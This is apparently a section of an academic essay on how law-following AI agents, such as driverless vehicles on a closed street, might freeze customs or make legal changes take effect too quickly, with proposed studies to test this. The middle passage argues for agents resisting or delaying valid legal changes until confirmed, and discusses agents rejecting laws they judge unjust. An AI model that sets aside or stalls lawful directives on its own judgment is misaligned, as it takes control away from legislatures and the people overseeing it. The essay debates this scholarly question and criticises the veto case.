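### Following change, resisting it or helping to make it

Some people worry that machines will keep norms from changing by obeying them too strictly. Communities often change a rule by first tolerating breaches of it. Suppose 40 drivers used to turn into Well Street on each holy day despite the closure, and residents gradually stopped objecting. If driverless vehicles replace 95% of those drivers and always keep out, only two drivers will turn in. Residents will then have few occasions to show that they no longer mind, and a machine that learns from sanctions will get little data,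 so the closure could continue even after the congregation is gone.

Advocates of legal alignment can draw a reply from Kolt and colleagues, who argue that law has its own procedures for change and that courts keep testing rules in real disputes. The rules a machine is meant to follow therefore change whenever the law does. This argument is convincing for statutes, which a legislature can amend whether or not anyone breaks them. It is less convincing for court-made law, because judges need disputes to rule on, and cautious agents that avoid every doubtful act would bring them fewer. It does not help with Well Street, whose custom has no amendment procedure.

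Machines can also make rules too easy to change. A government once had to instruct thousands of officials to take away a right, which took time and gave opponents a chance to go to court. If the officials are agents that read a central database, the new rule can take effect everywhere overnight. This is a reason for agents to resist some changes, and they should at least check that a change is legally valid. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* notes that a norm changes only through a legally recognised act, so an agent cannot infer a repeal from news reports. An agent that also rejected valid laws it considered unjust would give its developer a veto over the legislature. Delaying sweeping changes until a court or another public body has confirmed them seems safer, though it would also delay good reforms.

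A large fleet can't entirely avoid helping to make norms, because it influences what other drivers consider normal, but its operator can choose how to do it. The minibus could record how often it turned back from an empty Well Street and send the figures to the congregation and the council. These figures would replace some of the evidence that breaches used to supply. Driving in to see whether anyone objects would produce better evidence, but the company would be experimenting on people who had not agreed to it.

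Researchers could test part of this dispute by picking statutes with known amendment dates and measuring how long agents and human officials take to apply each change, and whether they still apply the old version to events that predate it. *LexKairos* (2026) already tests a simpler skill, whether a model can identify the version of a statute in force on a given date. If agents given text labelled with its dates applied amendments as quickly as officials, the worry about freezing would be unfounded for statutes. Researchers could also give agents a mixture of genuine and forged amendments. If an agent rejected both equally often, its resistance to change would not protect anyone from fraud.

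For customs, researchers could follow similar towns, some with many driverless vehicles and some with few, over several years and regularly ask residents which local rules they still want. If unwanted rules lasted longer in the towns with more driverless vehicles, the worry that encoding customs freezes them would be justified, and operators would have good reason to ask communities to renew their rules from time to time. In Well Street, that could mean asking the congregation once a year whether it still wants the street closed.
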